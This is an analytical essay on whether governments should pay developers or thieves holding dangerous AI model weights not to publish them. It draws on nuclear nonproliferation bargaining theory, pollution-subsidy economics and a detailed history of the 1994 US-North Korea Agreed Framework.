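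Volpe counts Japan as a success. It developed plutonium technology for civilian use in the 1960s, and its leaders quietly linked their nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then controlled. Washington gave the island back in 1972. Japan's promise not to build a bomb was believable partly because its power stations depended on foreign suppliers, which could cut it off if it built one. Volpe also counts Italy, West Germany, Libya's 2003 deal and the 1994 agreement with North Korea as successes.

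*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) compares South Korea, Japan and North Korea and finds the same threshold in each. Three countries are a small sample, and the way the theory measures promises is a weak point. Volpe accepts that whether an assurance is strong enough depends on the target's political judgement, so a promise may count as strong mainly because the target accepted it. The United States may also have had other reasons to return Okinawa to Japan.

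The gap between too little capability and too much is much narrower for AI weights than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme can spend years between first enriching uranium and building a bomb. An AI developer has no dangerous weights to release until training produces them, and can then publish them within hours. Its threat to release therefore becomes fully believable at about the same time that its promise not to release becomes almost impossible to check.

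The best time for a deal is probably before training finishes, or before the developer adds the dangerous data. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could check a promise not to train a model much more easily than a promise not to upload one. But the developer would then be in South Korea's position, and the government might find it cheaper to block the developer's chip supply than to pay.

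Some holders of model weights will offer not to release them because they are already in trouble. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, notes that governments sometimes start bargaining only after outsiders discover their nuclear programmes, hoping to use what has become a liability as leverage. A developer that expects a law against releasing its model might likewise try to get paid for withholding it before the law takes effect.

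### Copies and ageing

Promises not to build nuclear weapons rely on things that outsiders can see or damage. A country can leave its enrichment plants exposed to attack, accept limits that lengthen the time it would need to build a bomb, or depend on suppliers that would punish it for breaking its promise. A powerful third country can guarantee the deal, and domestic politicians who benefit from it can defend it.

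Few of these work well for weights. Even at two bytes each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Destroying the developer's data centre would not destroy a copy in a safe. A release also needs no long build-up that inspectors could notice. Punishment can still deter a company with customers and assets, or a state that fears sanctions, but only if the government can tell who published the file. A developer could release its own weights and blame a thief.

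A developer can keep secret copies and come back for more money, so a sensible government will pay less the first time. Suppose q is 0.5 and there is a 40% chance that the weights leak, or that the developer publishes them, despite the deal. Restraint is then worth $600 million instead of $1 billion, and the split price falls from $600 million to $400 million. If the chance of failure is 80%, no rent is left. An extortionist that wants a high price therefore has to prove that it can keep its word.

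A promise not to release model weights is easier to keep because models go out of date. Volpe points out that nuclear weapons, unlike other arms, don't go out of date, so a promise not to build them has to last indefinitely. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a promise to withhold a new model's hacking skills has to last only about half a year. Dangerous knowledge of biology might take more or less time to spread.

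Ageing also strengthens the payer's bargaining position. Each month of talks raises the chance that somebody else publishes an equivalent, so the government gains by stalling and the developer needs to settle quickly. This probably makes "pay now or we publish" only slightly more plausible than a similar threat from a forest owner, who can wait for years. With $1.1 billion on offer and only $200 million to gain from publishing, the developer should keep waiting unless the chance of a later deal falls below about 18%. If a rival's imminent release has pushed the chance that low, the developer's restraint is no longer worth much to the government.

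Publishing also destroys the threat. Once the weights are public, the developer has nothing left to sell until it trains another model.

### Threats that would hurt the holder

Now suppose the holder is a company that sells access to a closed model and would lose $100 million by publishing the weights. Shavell and Spier show that a one-off threat to publish should fail, because the company would only hurt itself by publishing after the government refused to pay, and the government knows this. The result assumes that the government is sure of the company's motives and that the company cannot threaten anything smaller than a full release.

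To prevent publication, a government has to offer at least as much as the company would gain from publishing. Suppose the government thinks there is a 5% chance that the company is bluffing about its business and really has $200 million to gain. Refusing to pay then carries an expected loss of $100 million, but offering $100 million would not reduce that loss, because a company with $200 million to gain would turn the offer down and publish. Only a company that never meant to publish would accept. An offer of $200 million is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 10%, or at least 20% if q is 0.5. Above that threshold, a company that would never publish can collect the same payment as a sincere one by imitating it.

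The holder's motives may be hard to read even for people who know it well. Some developers believe that AI models should be open and would accept a financial loss to publish theirs. Commey lists commercial reasons that an outsider could also miss. A release can draw other developers to a company's products, turn a competitor's main product into a free commodity or establish a technical standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. The more of that harm the holder would suffer, the less believable its threat is. In the running example, a holder that would suffer a tenth of the government's $2 billion loss gains nothing from a release. A threat from a state whose own banks and hospitals would come under attack is therefore less convincing than one from a small company that nobody could sue.

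The company could also threaten to take an action that only risks a release. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) adds this kind of threat to Shavell and Spier's model. The blackmailer can take a visible step that might cause a disaster but probably won't, like firing a shot over someone's head. This lets the blackmailer extract a stream of payments even if the disaster would hurt both sides.

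For example, the company might give a hundred more employees access to the weights, creating a 1% chance of a leak. The expected cost is $1 million to the company and $20 million to the government. The company will do it if it expects more than $1 million in return, and the government would pay up to $20 million to prevent it. The company can repeat this step, unlike a release, and each time it does so without a leak, it shows that it is willing to continue. The method works only if the government can see what the company is doing, and regulators may respond to the openly weakened security before anyone offers the company money.

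Alternatively, the company could give up control of the decision. It might schedule an automatic upload, or give a copy to an activist abroad with instructions to publish unless the government pays. Volpe describes a similar advantage for nuclear programmes, which keep moving towards a bomb unless the other side acts, so the target has the last clear chance to prevent disaster. But the more control the company gives up, the less it can promise that payment will prevent release, because the activist may publish even after the government has paid.

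A company may gain from releasing a model at a loss if doing so makes its later threats more believable. Suppose it expects to train more models and could demand $600 million not to release the next one. Publishing the current model at a loss of $100 million pays off if it raises the chance of collecting that later payment by more than about 17 percentage points. A thief with a single stolen file has no next model to demand payment for, but loses almost nothing by publishing, so a little spite is enough to make the threat believable.

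## Does paying one holder give others a reason to threaten?

In the running example, a government pays a developer $1.1 billion to prevent a release that would cost the government $2 billion, so it gains $900 million. This assumes that the payment doesn't change anyone else's plans. But other people might build or steal dangerous models in the hope of being paid too. A developer might plan harmful releases it doesn't want to make, so that it can charge for cancelling them. It might also refuse a fair offer now because it expects a larger one later.

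Economists have written about payments attracting newcomers and encouraging inflated plans since the 1960s, when they began to compare taxing polluters with paying them to stop. Research on nuclear programmes covers holding out for a better deal more fully.

### Paying polluters to stop

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people harmed by pollution can sometimes solve the problem themselves by paying the polluter to cut back. In *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, Oates and Baumol (1975) find this plausible only when each side has few people, because only then does each person see that their own part in the bargain matters. They add that even in a small group, some bargaining strategies can prevent an efficient outcome. A deal over model weights may begin with one government and one developer, but if it attracts newcomers, the group is no longer small and bargaining is less likely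 to work.

A government can also pay polluters by a standing rule, such as $50 for every tonne of smoke a factory doesn't emit. A factory that emits another tonne loses $50 under either this subsidy or a $50 tax, so the two seem to lead to the same cuts. Kamien, Schwartz and Dolbear challenged this symmetry between "bribes" and "charges" in 1966. Finkelshtain and Kislev (2004), in *Taxes and subsidies in a polluting and politically powerful industry*, place the 1966 paper among studies that account for firms entering and leaving the industry. These studies generally found that a tax leads to fewer firms, less pollution and lower production costs than a subsidy.

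Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains how paying polluters to pollute less can backfire. In the simplest case, every unit of output causes the same amount of pollution and no cleaning technology exists. Before the subsidy, firms just break even. With the subsidy, each firm produces and pollutes less but makes a profit. New firms enter until competition lowers the product's price enough to eliminate that profit. Customers buy more at the lower price, so total pollution ends up higher than it would have been without the subsidy. Kohn credits this discovery to William Baumol and Wallace Oates.

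However, pollution doesn't always rise. In simulations by the economist Stuart Mestelman, it fell if firms polluted less per unit of output as they shrank, or if new firms drove up the cost of scarce managers. Kohn adds that it can fall if firms can install cleaning equipment. Plott and Mestelman (1968), in *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, built a model in which paying polluters gives the best possible result and taxing them does not. They concluded that the answer depends on each model's features, not that paying is better in general.

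Training a leading AI model takes many chips and experienced researchers, and newcomers would bid up the price of both, much as Mestelman's new firms bid up the cost of managers. This limits how many developers a payment could attract, but it wouldn't deter people who steal models. New firms in Kohn's industry also pollute to sell something, whereas a newcomer with a dangerous model may not want to release it. More newcomers could therefore raise the amount the government pays without leading to more releases.

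### What newcomers cost

Suppose a newcomer could build a threatening model for $300 million and thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will pay it $1.1 billion. Its expected payment is $550 million, so it expects to gain $250 million. Building the model is worthwhile whenever the chance of payment is above about 27%. If newcomers put that chance at 10% before the first deal, they would have expected to lose $190 million and stayed away. The first payment attracts them only if it raises their estimate above 27%.

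Each newcomer costs the government $550 million on average. One newcomer reduces the $900 million gain from the first deal to $350 million, and two turn it into a $200 million loss.

These figures assume that the newcomers are bluffing and would keep their weights private if the government refused to pay, so paying them prevents no harm. Suppose instead that they would publish if refused, each gaining $200 million and causing a separate $2 billion of harm. The government pays $1.1 billion half the time and suffers the $2 billion of harm the other half, so each newcomer costs it $1.55 billion on average.

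| Newcomers attracted | Government's result if they are bluffing | Government's result if they would publish |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900 million gain | $900 million gain |
| One | $350 million gain | $650 million loss |
| Two | $200 million loss | $2.2 billion loss |

If the two newcomers' models were equivalent to the first developer's, the same harm could happen only once, and the loss in the bottom right corner would be $1.7 billion. The government could avoid all these releases by paying every newcomer $1.1 billion, but paying even one would turn the government's gain into a $200 million loss.

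Newcomers who would really publish if refused are hard for a payer to deal with. Nobody in this example would build a model just to publish it, since that would cost $300 million and earn $200 million. But once a newcomer has spent the $300 million, publishing is profitable, so it can truthfully say that it will publish if refused, even though it built the model only to be paid. By Nozick's test, its proposal is an offer if the baseline is set after the model exists and a threat if it is set before.

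The first payment does no damage if a newcomer would have built and published its model anyway. For example, a developer that expects $400 million from an open release has a good reason to spend $300 million on training, even if it expects no payment from the government. If the two split the gains from a deal evenly, the government would pay the developer $1.2 billion and be $800 million better off than if the model were released. So one can't blame a payment for the claims that follow it without knowing how many of the claimants would have had dangerous models anyway.

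Competition among newcomers also limits their number. Suppose the government will pay for only one more model and chooses at random among those who ask. With three newcomers, each has a one-in-three chance, worth about $367 million, which is more than the $300 million cost of building a model. A fourth would reduce this to $275 million, so it stays out. The three have then spent $900 million to compete for $1.1 billion, much as Kohn's new firms compete away the profit from a subsidy. The two that aren't paid also still have a dangerous model that someone could steal. If a thief could copy a model for $5 million, trying would be worthwhile at any chance of payment above about half a percent.

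The first deal helps newcomers even if the government pays secretly and they never hear of it. Paying for restraint keeps the capability scarce, so a second holder has something to sell.

### How many bluffers can a payer support?

Bluffers can get paid only if some other claimants are sincere, because a government that knew every newcomer was bluffing would pay none of them. If each sincere threat would cause $2 billion of harm, paying $1.1 billion to someone whose motives are unknown makes sense only if there is at least a 55% chance that they are sincere. With eleven sincere claimants and nine bluffers, the government would pay $22 billion to prevent $22 billion of harm, so the payments to bluffers would cancel out its gain from paying the sincere claimants. If there were a tenth bluffer, the government would do better to refuse everyone.

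The two-newcomer calculation is therefore somewhat pessimistic. If everyone making threats is bluffing, a government would pay half the time only if it misjudged them or had another reason to pay, such as fear of being blamed for a release.

*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) examines a similar problem with governments that may or may not want nuclear weapons. In its model, a "motivated" government benefits from having the bomb and a "normal" one does not, but a stronger rival can't tell which it faces. The rival can attack, offer payment or do nothing. Benson and Wen call using this uncertainty to get paid "extortion by ambiguity." It works when the risk is high enough for the rival to pay but too low to justify an attack, and a government that has built nothing can also accept the money.

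Benson and Wen point out a puzzle in this strategy. If uncertainty about whether a weapon exists is enough to bring in money, nobody needs to bear the cost of building one. But then nobody has a reason to believe that a weapon exists, so the payments stop.

Benson and Wen find that a government can extort as much from a rival with inspections as without them. Inspections may even make the rival more willing to pay, because it is less likely to waste its money. Inspectors in their model can see whether a government has built a weapon but not how much it wants one.

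The same would be true of inspections of AI models. Tests could show whether a newcomer has a dangerous model, which would expose anyone bluffing, but not whether the newcomer would publish the weights. Better tests might therefore make payment more likely for anyone with a dangerous model, including a newcomer that built one only to be paid. In Benson and Wen's model, payment also buys disarmament that the rival can verify, whereas nobody can verify that a developer has deleted its last copy of the weights.

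### Planning harm in order to cancel it

A subsidy for cutting pollution needs a baseline to measure the cuts against. In Finkelshtain and Kislev's model, the government pays a fixed rate for each unit by which a firm's output, and so its pollution, stays below a set level. If the government sets this level without looking at the firm's own record, the firm can't affect it. Suppose instead that the government uses the firm's emissions in the year before the programme, and then pays $50 a year for each tonne below that level for ten years. A factory that emits an extra 1,000 tonnes in that earlier year and then returns to normal will collect an extra $500,000. Finkelshtain and Kislev credit the economist Anthony Fisher with pointing out in 1981 that firms could pollute more in anticipation of future subsidies.

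A developer could do something similar with its release plans. Suppose it intends to publish one model this year. It hears about a fund that pays developers not to release models, announces three releases, accepts money to cancel two, and publishes the one it had planned. The fund can report that it prevented two releases, but the public is no safer.

Announcing a release takes little effort, so a sensible fund would discount announcements. A developer could make its plans more convincing by preparing for an open release, for example by signing up customers who want to run the model on their own machines. If this raises its gain from publishing from $200 million to $300 million, the even-split price rises by $50 million, and the developer would profit as long as the preparations cost less than that. Inflating the price this way is more dangerous than making a false announcement, because the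 preparations would also make the release more likely if talks failed.

Payments can also lead recipients to lobby for more. Finkelshtain and Kislev study an industry that rewards politicians with campaign help, letters of support or outright bribes. Firms lobby for a pollution tax below the damage that pollution does, or for a subsidy above it. If the number of firms is fixed, the inflated subsidy cuts pollution by more than is worthwhile, but if new firms can enter, it leaves more pollution than no policy at all. This happens even though everyone in the model has full information and nobody exaggerates their baseline. If developers came to depend on a restraint fund, they would have a similar reason to lobby for larger payments, however dangerous their models really were.

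A developer can push this only so far. If the government refuses to pay, the developer has to publish models it would rather keep private or admit that it exaggerated its plans. A developer with customers and a reputation may not want to risk either. The risk is smaller for a state that can keep its plans vague and blame a cancellation on technical problems.

### Holding out for a late deal

A payment can also encourage a holder to move towards a more dangerous position before settling. Bas and Coe theorise in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) that governments tend to make deals over nuclear programmes either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success.

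A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, because a state that is close to having a bomb gives up more by stopping than one that has only begun. A late deal also has stronger enforcement, because a state that cheats on it faces immediate conflict, while a state that cheats on an early deal faces only sanctions. A state that expects to be offered a late deal will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme.

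Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. The record can show when deals were made, but it is harder to establish why a state turned down an early offer, since a government that wanted the bomb for its own sake would have refused too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI developer hasn't yet trained its model. Training would cost $300 million and have an 80% chance of producing something dangerous enough to earn a $1.1 billion payment. If the government waits, it expects to pay $880 million. The developer expects to make $580 million after training costs, so it will refuse any early offer below that. Any early price between $580 million and $880 million would leave both better off, because it would avoid spending $300 million to train a model that the government doesn't want released.

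But the developer could take $600 million now, train the model in secret and come back for the $1.1 billion. It will keep an early deal only if it expects to lose more than $580 million by cheating. If sanctions can't impose a loss that large, the government is better off waiting, even though it will pay more.

With AI models, enforcement weakens over time, because cutting off a developer's chips can stop training but can't recall weights that already exist. So the later a developer promises not to release a model, the less a government should be willing to pay. The lower payment and the risk that a competitor publishes first both give the developer less reason to wait. Delay is probably a greater danger with states that make their own chips, because a foreign government can't easily cut off their supply at any stage.

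### When payments are accepted at once and hold

The political scientist William Spaniel is more optimistic about paying for restraint. His *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would lose power if it did. The two bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end. If the rival can credibly threaten to attack, the state doesn't build and the rival needn't offer concessions. If weapons cost too much, the state doesn't build either. Between these extremes, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state immediately accepts.

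Such a deal could hold in the earlier example, where a developer can build a model for $300 million and then charge $1.1 billion not to release it. Its option to build is worth $800 million. At 10% interest, the government can match this by paying $80 million a year for as long as the developer doesn't build. The developer gains nothing by building anyway, because it would lose the payments and net the same $800 million. If the government stopped paying, the developer would build the model and charge the full $1.1 billion, so the government has no reason to stop. The deal works for both sides because it saves the $300 million of building the model. In this example the government keeps the whole saving, but the two could also share it.

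*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) lists Libya, South Korea and Australia as successes. South Korea is a questionable example because, in Volpe's account, it gave in to an American threat. That is closer to Spaniel's case in which a threat makes payment unnecessary.

The post also explains why the state being paid may not want weapons to be too cheap. If they were, it would gain so much power by building them that its rival would rather attack than pay. The state does best when the cost is bearable but high enough to make building weapons unattractive. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, an abstract of a talk by Spaniel, efforts to make nuclear weapons more expensive often benefit both sides.

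The first version of the model assumes that nobody can build in secret, which fails if a developer quietly adds dangerous biology papers to its data or a thief copies a file. The model also requires the government to know what the developer's option to build is worth. Spaniel finds that if the rival is uncertain about a state's ability to build or what the state has already done, the best offer may leave some chance that the state builds anyway.

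For example, suppose the government doesn't know whether building would cost the developer $300 million or $700 million. The option is worth $800 million in the first case and $400 million in the second. An $800 million offer prevents building in both cases. A $400 million offer prevents it only in the second, and in the first the government has to pay $1.1 billion later. The smaller offer is cheaper on average if the chance of the first case is below 57%. A government trying to save money could therefore knowingly accept a roughly even chance that the developer builds the model.

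Spaniel's model and Bas and Coe's theory also differ on the role of conflict. In Spaniel's model, a credible threat of attack makes payment unnecessary, whereas Bas and Coe argue that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without it. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. A government that can see every step of a programme can deter it with a threat alone, but one that has to guess may end up in a conflict that both sides would make concessions to avoid. Dangerous models are easier to hide than enrichment plants, so Bas and Coe's theory is probably the better guide once training is over.

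Spaniel's model has only two parties, so even if it is right about the state that receives the payments, it doesn't cover how others will respond when they see the deal. If five developers could each build an equivalent AI model for $300 million and demand $80 million a year not to, the government would have to pay $400 million a year. At 10% interest, those payments are worth $4 billion, twice the harm the government wants to prevent. Making AI models more expensive to build would reduce what every developer could demand. At a building cost of $900 million, each developer's option to build would be worth only $200 million, or $20 million a year. Above $1.1 billion, nobody would build a model just to be paid for withholding it.

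Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, which summarises Spaniel's argument, concludes that explaining why nuclear weapons spread requires explaining why bargaining fails. One reason it might fail is that both sides expect a long future together.

### A long future makes both sides stubborn

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts the common view in international relations that governments are more likely to honor a deal if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because a cheat stands to lose more. But he argues that this expectation can also make a deal harder to reach, because the longer its terms will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better ones.

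In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two possible agreements, one favouring each state. Both lose out until one gives in and accepts the other's terms. After that, either state can cheat, and the other will notice only after a delay. A deal is easier to enforce if cheating is quickly detected, brings little immediate gain and leads to a damaging breakdown.

Suppose a payer and a state with a dangerous model could share benefits worth $1 billion a year. One draft agreement gives the payer $750 million and the state $250 million, and the other reverses the shares. Each side also loses $250 million a year until they agree. If they don't settle immediately, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of five years at a 10% interest rate. At 5%, when both care more about the future, it is ten years. Fearon allows only two drafts for simplicity. Most negotiators can suggest compromises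 between them, so the real delay might be shorter, though the need to win over interest groups and officials at home can make new proposals difficult.

The prospect of future payments from a permanent restraint fund would therefore give holders a reason to keep their promises, but it might also make deals harder to reach. A holder that knows the fund will still have money next year has less reason to accept today's offer, and the terms of the first deal may set a pattern for many later ones. Fearon makes a similar point about international institutions, which can encourage hard bargaining by making future dealings more certain.

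AI models go out of date, which has the opposite effect. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will end soon. But the holder then has fewer future payments to lose by cheating, so the deal may be harder to enforce.

Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. If a holder charges nearly as much as its restraint is worth to the payer, the payer has little reason to keep paying. Fearon notes that if neither side expects a deal to last, neither has a reason to bargain seriously over its terms. A holder might then agree to almost anything, take the first payment and keep its copy of the weights.

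Fearon also considers what happens when one side reopens an agreement that is already working, as the United States has done by threatening tariffs unless its trading partners offered better access to their markets. A paid developer could similarly make a new threat each time it trained a stronger model or found a way to make the stored one more dangerous, and it would already know that the government pays.

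## Did the 1994 Agreed Framework reward North Korea for threatening to build a bomb?

In October 1994 the United States signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for oil, reactors and better relations. Critics called this giving in to blackmail. The United States spent eight years paying North Korea, which kept making new demands, including money or food for letting Americans visit an underground site and a billion dollars a year to stop exporting missiles.

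### From the threat to the deal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. An essay from about 1997, published by the Hoover Institution, suggests that North Korea joined because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying four power reactors. If the essay is right, North Korea first agreed to nuclear restraint in exchange for reactors that the Soviet Union never delivered.

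In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors found signs that it had separated more and asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in three months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022), North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, after the United States gave assurances against the use of force. In July it proposed replacing its reactors with modern ones supplied by the United States.

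The talks stalled, and in May 1994 North Korea unloaded 8,000 fuel rods from its working reactor without inspectors present, which destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. President Clinton said he would seek United Nations sanctions, which North Korea had already said it would treat as a declaration of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and got Kim Il Sung to agree to a freeze. The United States and North Korea signed the full agreement on 21 October.

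### What each side promised

North Korea agreed to shut its 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant that separated plutonium from used fuel, and to stop building two larger reactors. It also agreed to stay in the NPT, let the IAEA monitor the freeze and eventually send the 8,000 rods abroad. It didn't have to dismantle anything until the new reactors it had been promised were nearly finished, or show inspectors the disputed waste sites until much of the construction was done.

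In return, the United States promised to arrange two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, costing about $4 billion, by 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. North Korea made the fuel for its own reactors, but it would have to import the enriched uranium that light-water reactors need. The two governments would also move towards normal diplomatic and trade relations.

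America's allies took on most of the cost. *Breach of Contract in Korea* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 1998) reports that South Korea agreed to pay 70% of the reactors' cost, by then estimated at $4.6 billion, and Japan another $1 billion. The United States mainly bought oil and had spent about $134 million by October 1998. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), ran the project.

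Much of this package was rent. The new reactors would have had about eight times the electrical capacity of the ones North Korea gave up, so about seven eighths of the new capacity exceeded its opportunity cost. According to the Hoover essay, even this comparison is generous, because the old reactors were apparently meant for making plutonium. The oil figure was calculated as if the two unfinished reactors would have opened on time and run constantly at full power. But North Korea was also giving up a possible deterrent, which has no market price, against a country it was still technically at war with.

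### Payment for obeying a treaty

Critics objected that the deal paid North Korea to keep a promise it had already made. Two weeks after the signing, Plunk (1994) complained in a Heritage Foundation report, *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang*, that North Korea would get oil, trade and recognition early but could put off many of its duties for up to ten years. Plunk warned that a country such as Iran might learn to take benefits first and promise concessions later. Four Republican senators asked Clinton how the deal differed from "submission to North Korean nuclear blackmail."

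Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, replied that North Korea had accepted stricter limits than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required (Wilborn 1995, *Strategic Implications of the U.S.-DPRK Framework Agreement*). The NPT lets members run reactors and even separate plutonium, provided inspectors can watch. The Hoover essay opposes the deal but also states that North Korea would have been within the rules if it had let inspectors see what it was doing.

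The Agreed Framework combined extortion with compensation. North Korea was already obliged to give inspectors access to the waste sites, so demanding compensation for that access was a threat by Nozick's test. It had no duty to close its reactors and reprocessing plant, so its proposal to close them in return for compensation looks more like an offer. The United States got the closures almost at once and agreed to wait years for the inspections.

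### Late oil and slow reactors

North Korea froze its facilities on 2 November 1994, almost three weeks early, and the first oil arrived on 18 January 1995. After that the payers fell behind. Congress was reluctant to fund the deal, and KEDO's debts reached as much as $50 million by 1998, according to Curtis Martin's *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (1999). The Arms Control Association reported that at the end of that year KEDO still had to deliver 109,000 of the 500,000 tons of oil it owed. Builders did not pour the foundation for the first reactor until August 2002, a year before both reactors were supposed to be finished.

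In the summer of 1998 North Korea stopped sealing its used fuel rods in canisters and threatened to reprocess some of them. In *Potential Crisis in the Agreed Framework*, Flake (1998) lists North Korea's demands as relief from sanctions, progress on the reactors and oil deliveries on time. Flake thought the complaints behind these demands had some basis. A party to a contract can usually stop performing its side if it hasn't received what it was promised, so threatening to stop isn't necessarily extortion.

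But North Korea had caused some of the delays itself. In September 1996, one of its submarines landed commandos in South Korea. South Korea suspended its work on the reactors and demanded an apology, and North Korea threatened to restart its nuclear programme if the project didn't move forward. According to the Hoover essay, the State Department then considered offering North Korea more aid in return for a gesture of regret. In August 1998, North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and Japan withheld its funding for the reactors until November.

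Martin argues that disputes over other issues helped undo the deal. The Clinton administration had tried to keep the deal separate from them, so that an argument over missiles or submarines wouldn't restart plutonium production. But Congress attached conditions about missiles and troop deployments to the oil money. Martin also thinks it was a mistake to leave the largest rewards until last. The long schedule was supposed to build trust, but each delay made both sides wonder whether they would ever get what they had bargained for.

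A fund that pays developers to withhold AI weights could have the same problem if a legislature voted on its budget every year. A developer whose payment was late would have a legitimate complaint and could use it to justify threatening to publish them.

### Food for a visit to Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that a huge underground site near the village of Kumchang-ri was part of a secret nuclear programme. North Korea asked for $300 million to let them see it. It dropped that demand by the end of the year, but in February 1999 it asked for a million tons of grain, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. On 16 March the two governments announced that Americans could visit in May and that the United States would support a pilot project to help North Korea grow more potatoes.

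American officials publicly denied that food aid was given in exchange for the visit, but some anonymously linked the two. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* mentions press reports of a confidential promise of 500,000 tons of food. Six days after the deal, the State Department announced another 100,000 tons. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Representative Benjamin Gilman complained that access had taken almost 600,000 tons of food and worried that other "rogue nations" would start demanding compensation for obeying international agreements.

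It is hard to say how much of this food was payment for the visit. North Korea was suffering a famine, and the United States had pledged 500,000 tons in 1998 in response to appeals from the World Food Program. If the United States would have sent similar amounts anyway, the visit cost little more than the potato project.

The inspectors found no evidence of nuclear activity in May 1999, and nothing had changed when they returned a year later. North Korea may therefore have earned food by letting Americans inspect a harmless site, which resembles what Benson and Wen call "extortion by ambiguity." But Martin believes the Agreed Framework would certainly have broken down without a settlement over the site, so Washington also gained from the deal. An AI developer could similarly charge a worried government for permission to test a model that turned out to be harmless.

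### A billion dollars to stop exporting missiles

North Korea's missile exports are the closest parallel to publishing AI weights, because they spread a dangerous capability to others, including Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The exports broke no treaty that North Korea had signed, since the main international agreement on missile sales is voluntary. A payer would likewise have no violation to point to if a developer had every legal right to publish.

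Israel was the first country to discuss a price with North Korea for not selling missiles. In 1992 North Korea asked Israel to invest in a flooded gold mine. In June 1993 an Israeli diplomat, Eytan Bentsur, met North Korean officials in Beijing to try to stop a reported sale of 150 Nodong missiles to Iran, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*.

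The sum discussed was $1 billion, but accounts differ on what form it would take. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli-North Korean Fusion* described investments in gold mines and other projects. Quinones, a former State Department official, recalls in *VOA Note #18* (2008) that Israel was willing to pay cash, establish diplomatic relations and send its prime minister to Pyongyang. His details may be wrong, because he wrote fifteen years later and describes Lawrence Eagleburger as running the State Department in July 1993, months after the administration Eagleburger served had left office. Bentsur later said that North Korea wanted the aid but did not promise to end its sales, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-official details Israel-North Korea talks* (2007).

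Israel ended the talks in August 1993 at American request. Quinones explains that Washington expected North Korea to demand similar terms from the United States. Space Daily's *Israel tried to persuade NKorea on weapons* adds that Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin doubted North Korea's commitment. Governments worried about the same AI model could disagree similarly. One might think a payment well worth making, while the others feared that the recipient would then demand similar payments from them.

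North Korea kept asking for money after the 1994 agreement. *North Korea Tried to Extort $1 Billion From Israel* (The Algemeiner, 2018) cites a defector's book that describes a 1999 meeting in a Stockholm cafe, where a North Korean ambassador offered Israel an end to missile sales to Iran and Syria for $1 billion in cash. Israel reportedly refused. That year North Korea also sought $3 billion over three years from the United States. *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume* (Wagner) reports that North Korea repeated its demand for $1 billion a year in July 2000. The American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, said that North Korea shouldn't get cash for "stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place." The following month, Kim Jong Il suggested that the United States could instead launch two or three North Korean satellites a year, at a cost of about $900 million, according to AFP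 (2000).

The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update 2000* (2000) cites a State Department estimate that North Korea had earned nearly $1 billion from missile sales over the previous decade, or about $100 million a year. About 90% of a payment of $1 billion a year would therefore have been rent, meaning money beyond the income North Korea would have lost. The demand made to Israel in 1993 was much more modest, since a single payment of $1 billion invested at 10% interest would bring in $100 million a year, roughly enough to replace the missile income permanently.

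North Korea's asking price therefore rose about tenfold in seven years, although nobody had paid it to stop exporting missiles. The Agreed Framework may have encouraged North Korea to ask for more, but it can't have given it the idea of charging for restraint, since the talks with Israel came more than a year earlier. The later figure may also have been an opening bid that North Korea didn't expect anyone to accept.

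The United States refused to pay cash, but in September 1999 North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles while talks continued, in return for a partial lifting of sanctions. It launched none until July 2006, but it kept exporting missiles. In December 2002 Spanish and American forces intercepted a ship carrying Scud missiles to Yemen, but let the delivery go ahead because they had no legal authority to seize the cargo. Wendy Sherman, who had advised Clinton on North Korea, wrote that a deal to end the exports had been "tantalizingly close" when Clinton left office. Former officials said that one of the last obstacles was how to verify the deal.

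### How the Agreed Framework collapsed

In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly told North Korean officials that the United States knew about a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb. Washington announced that the officials had admitted to it, but North Korea repeatedly denied that they had. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors.

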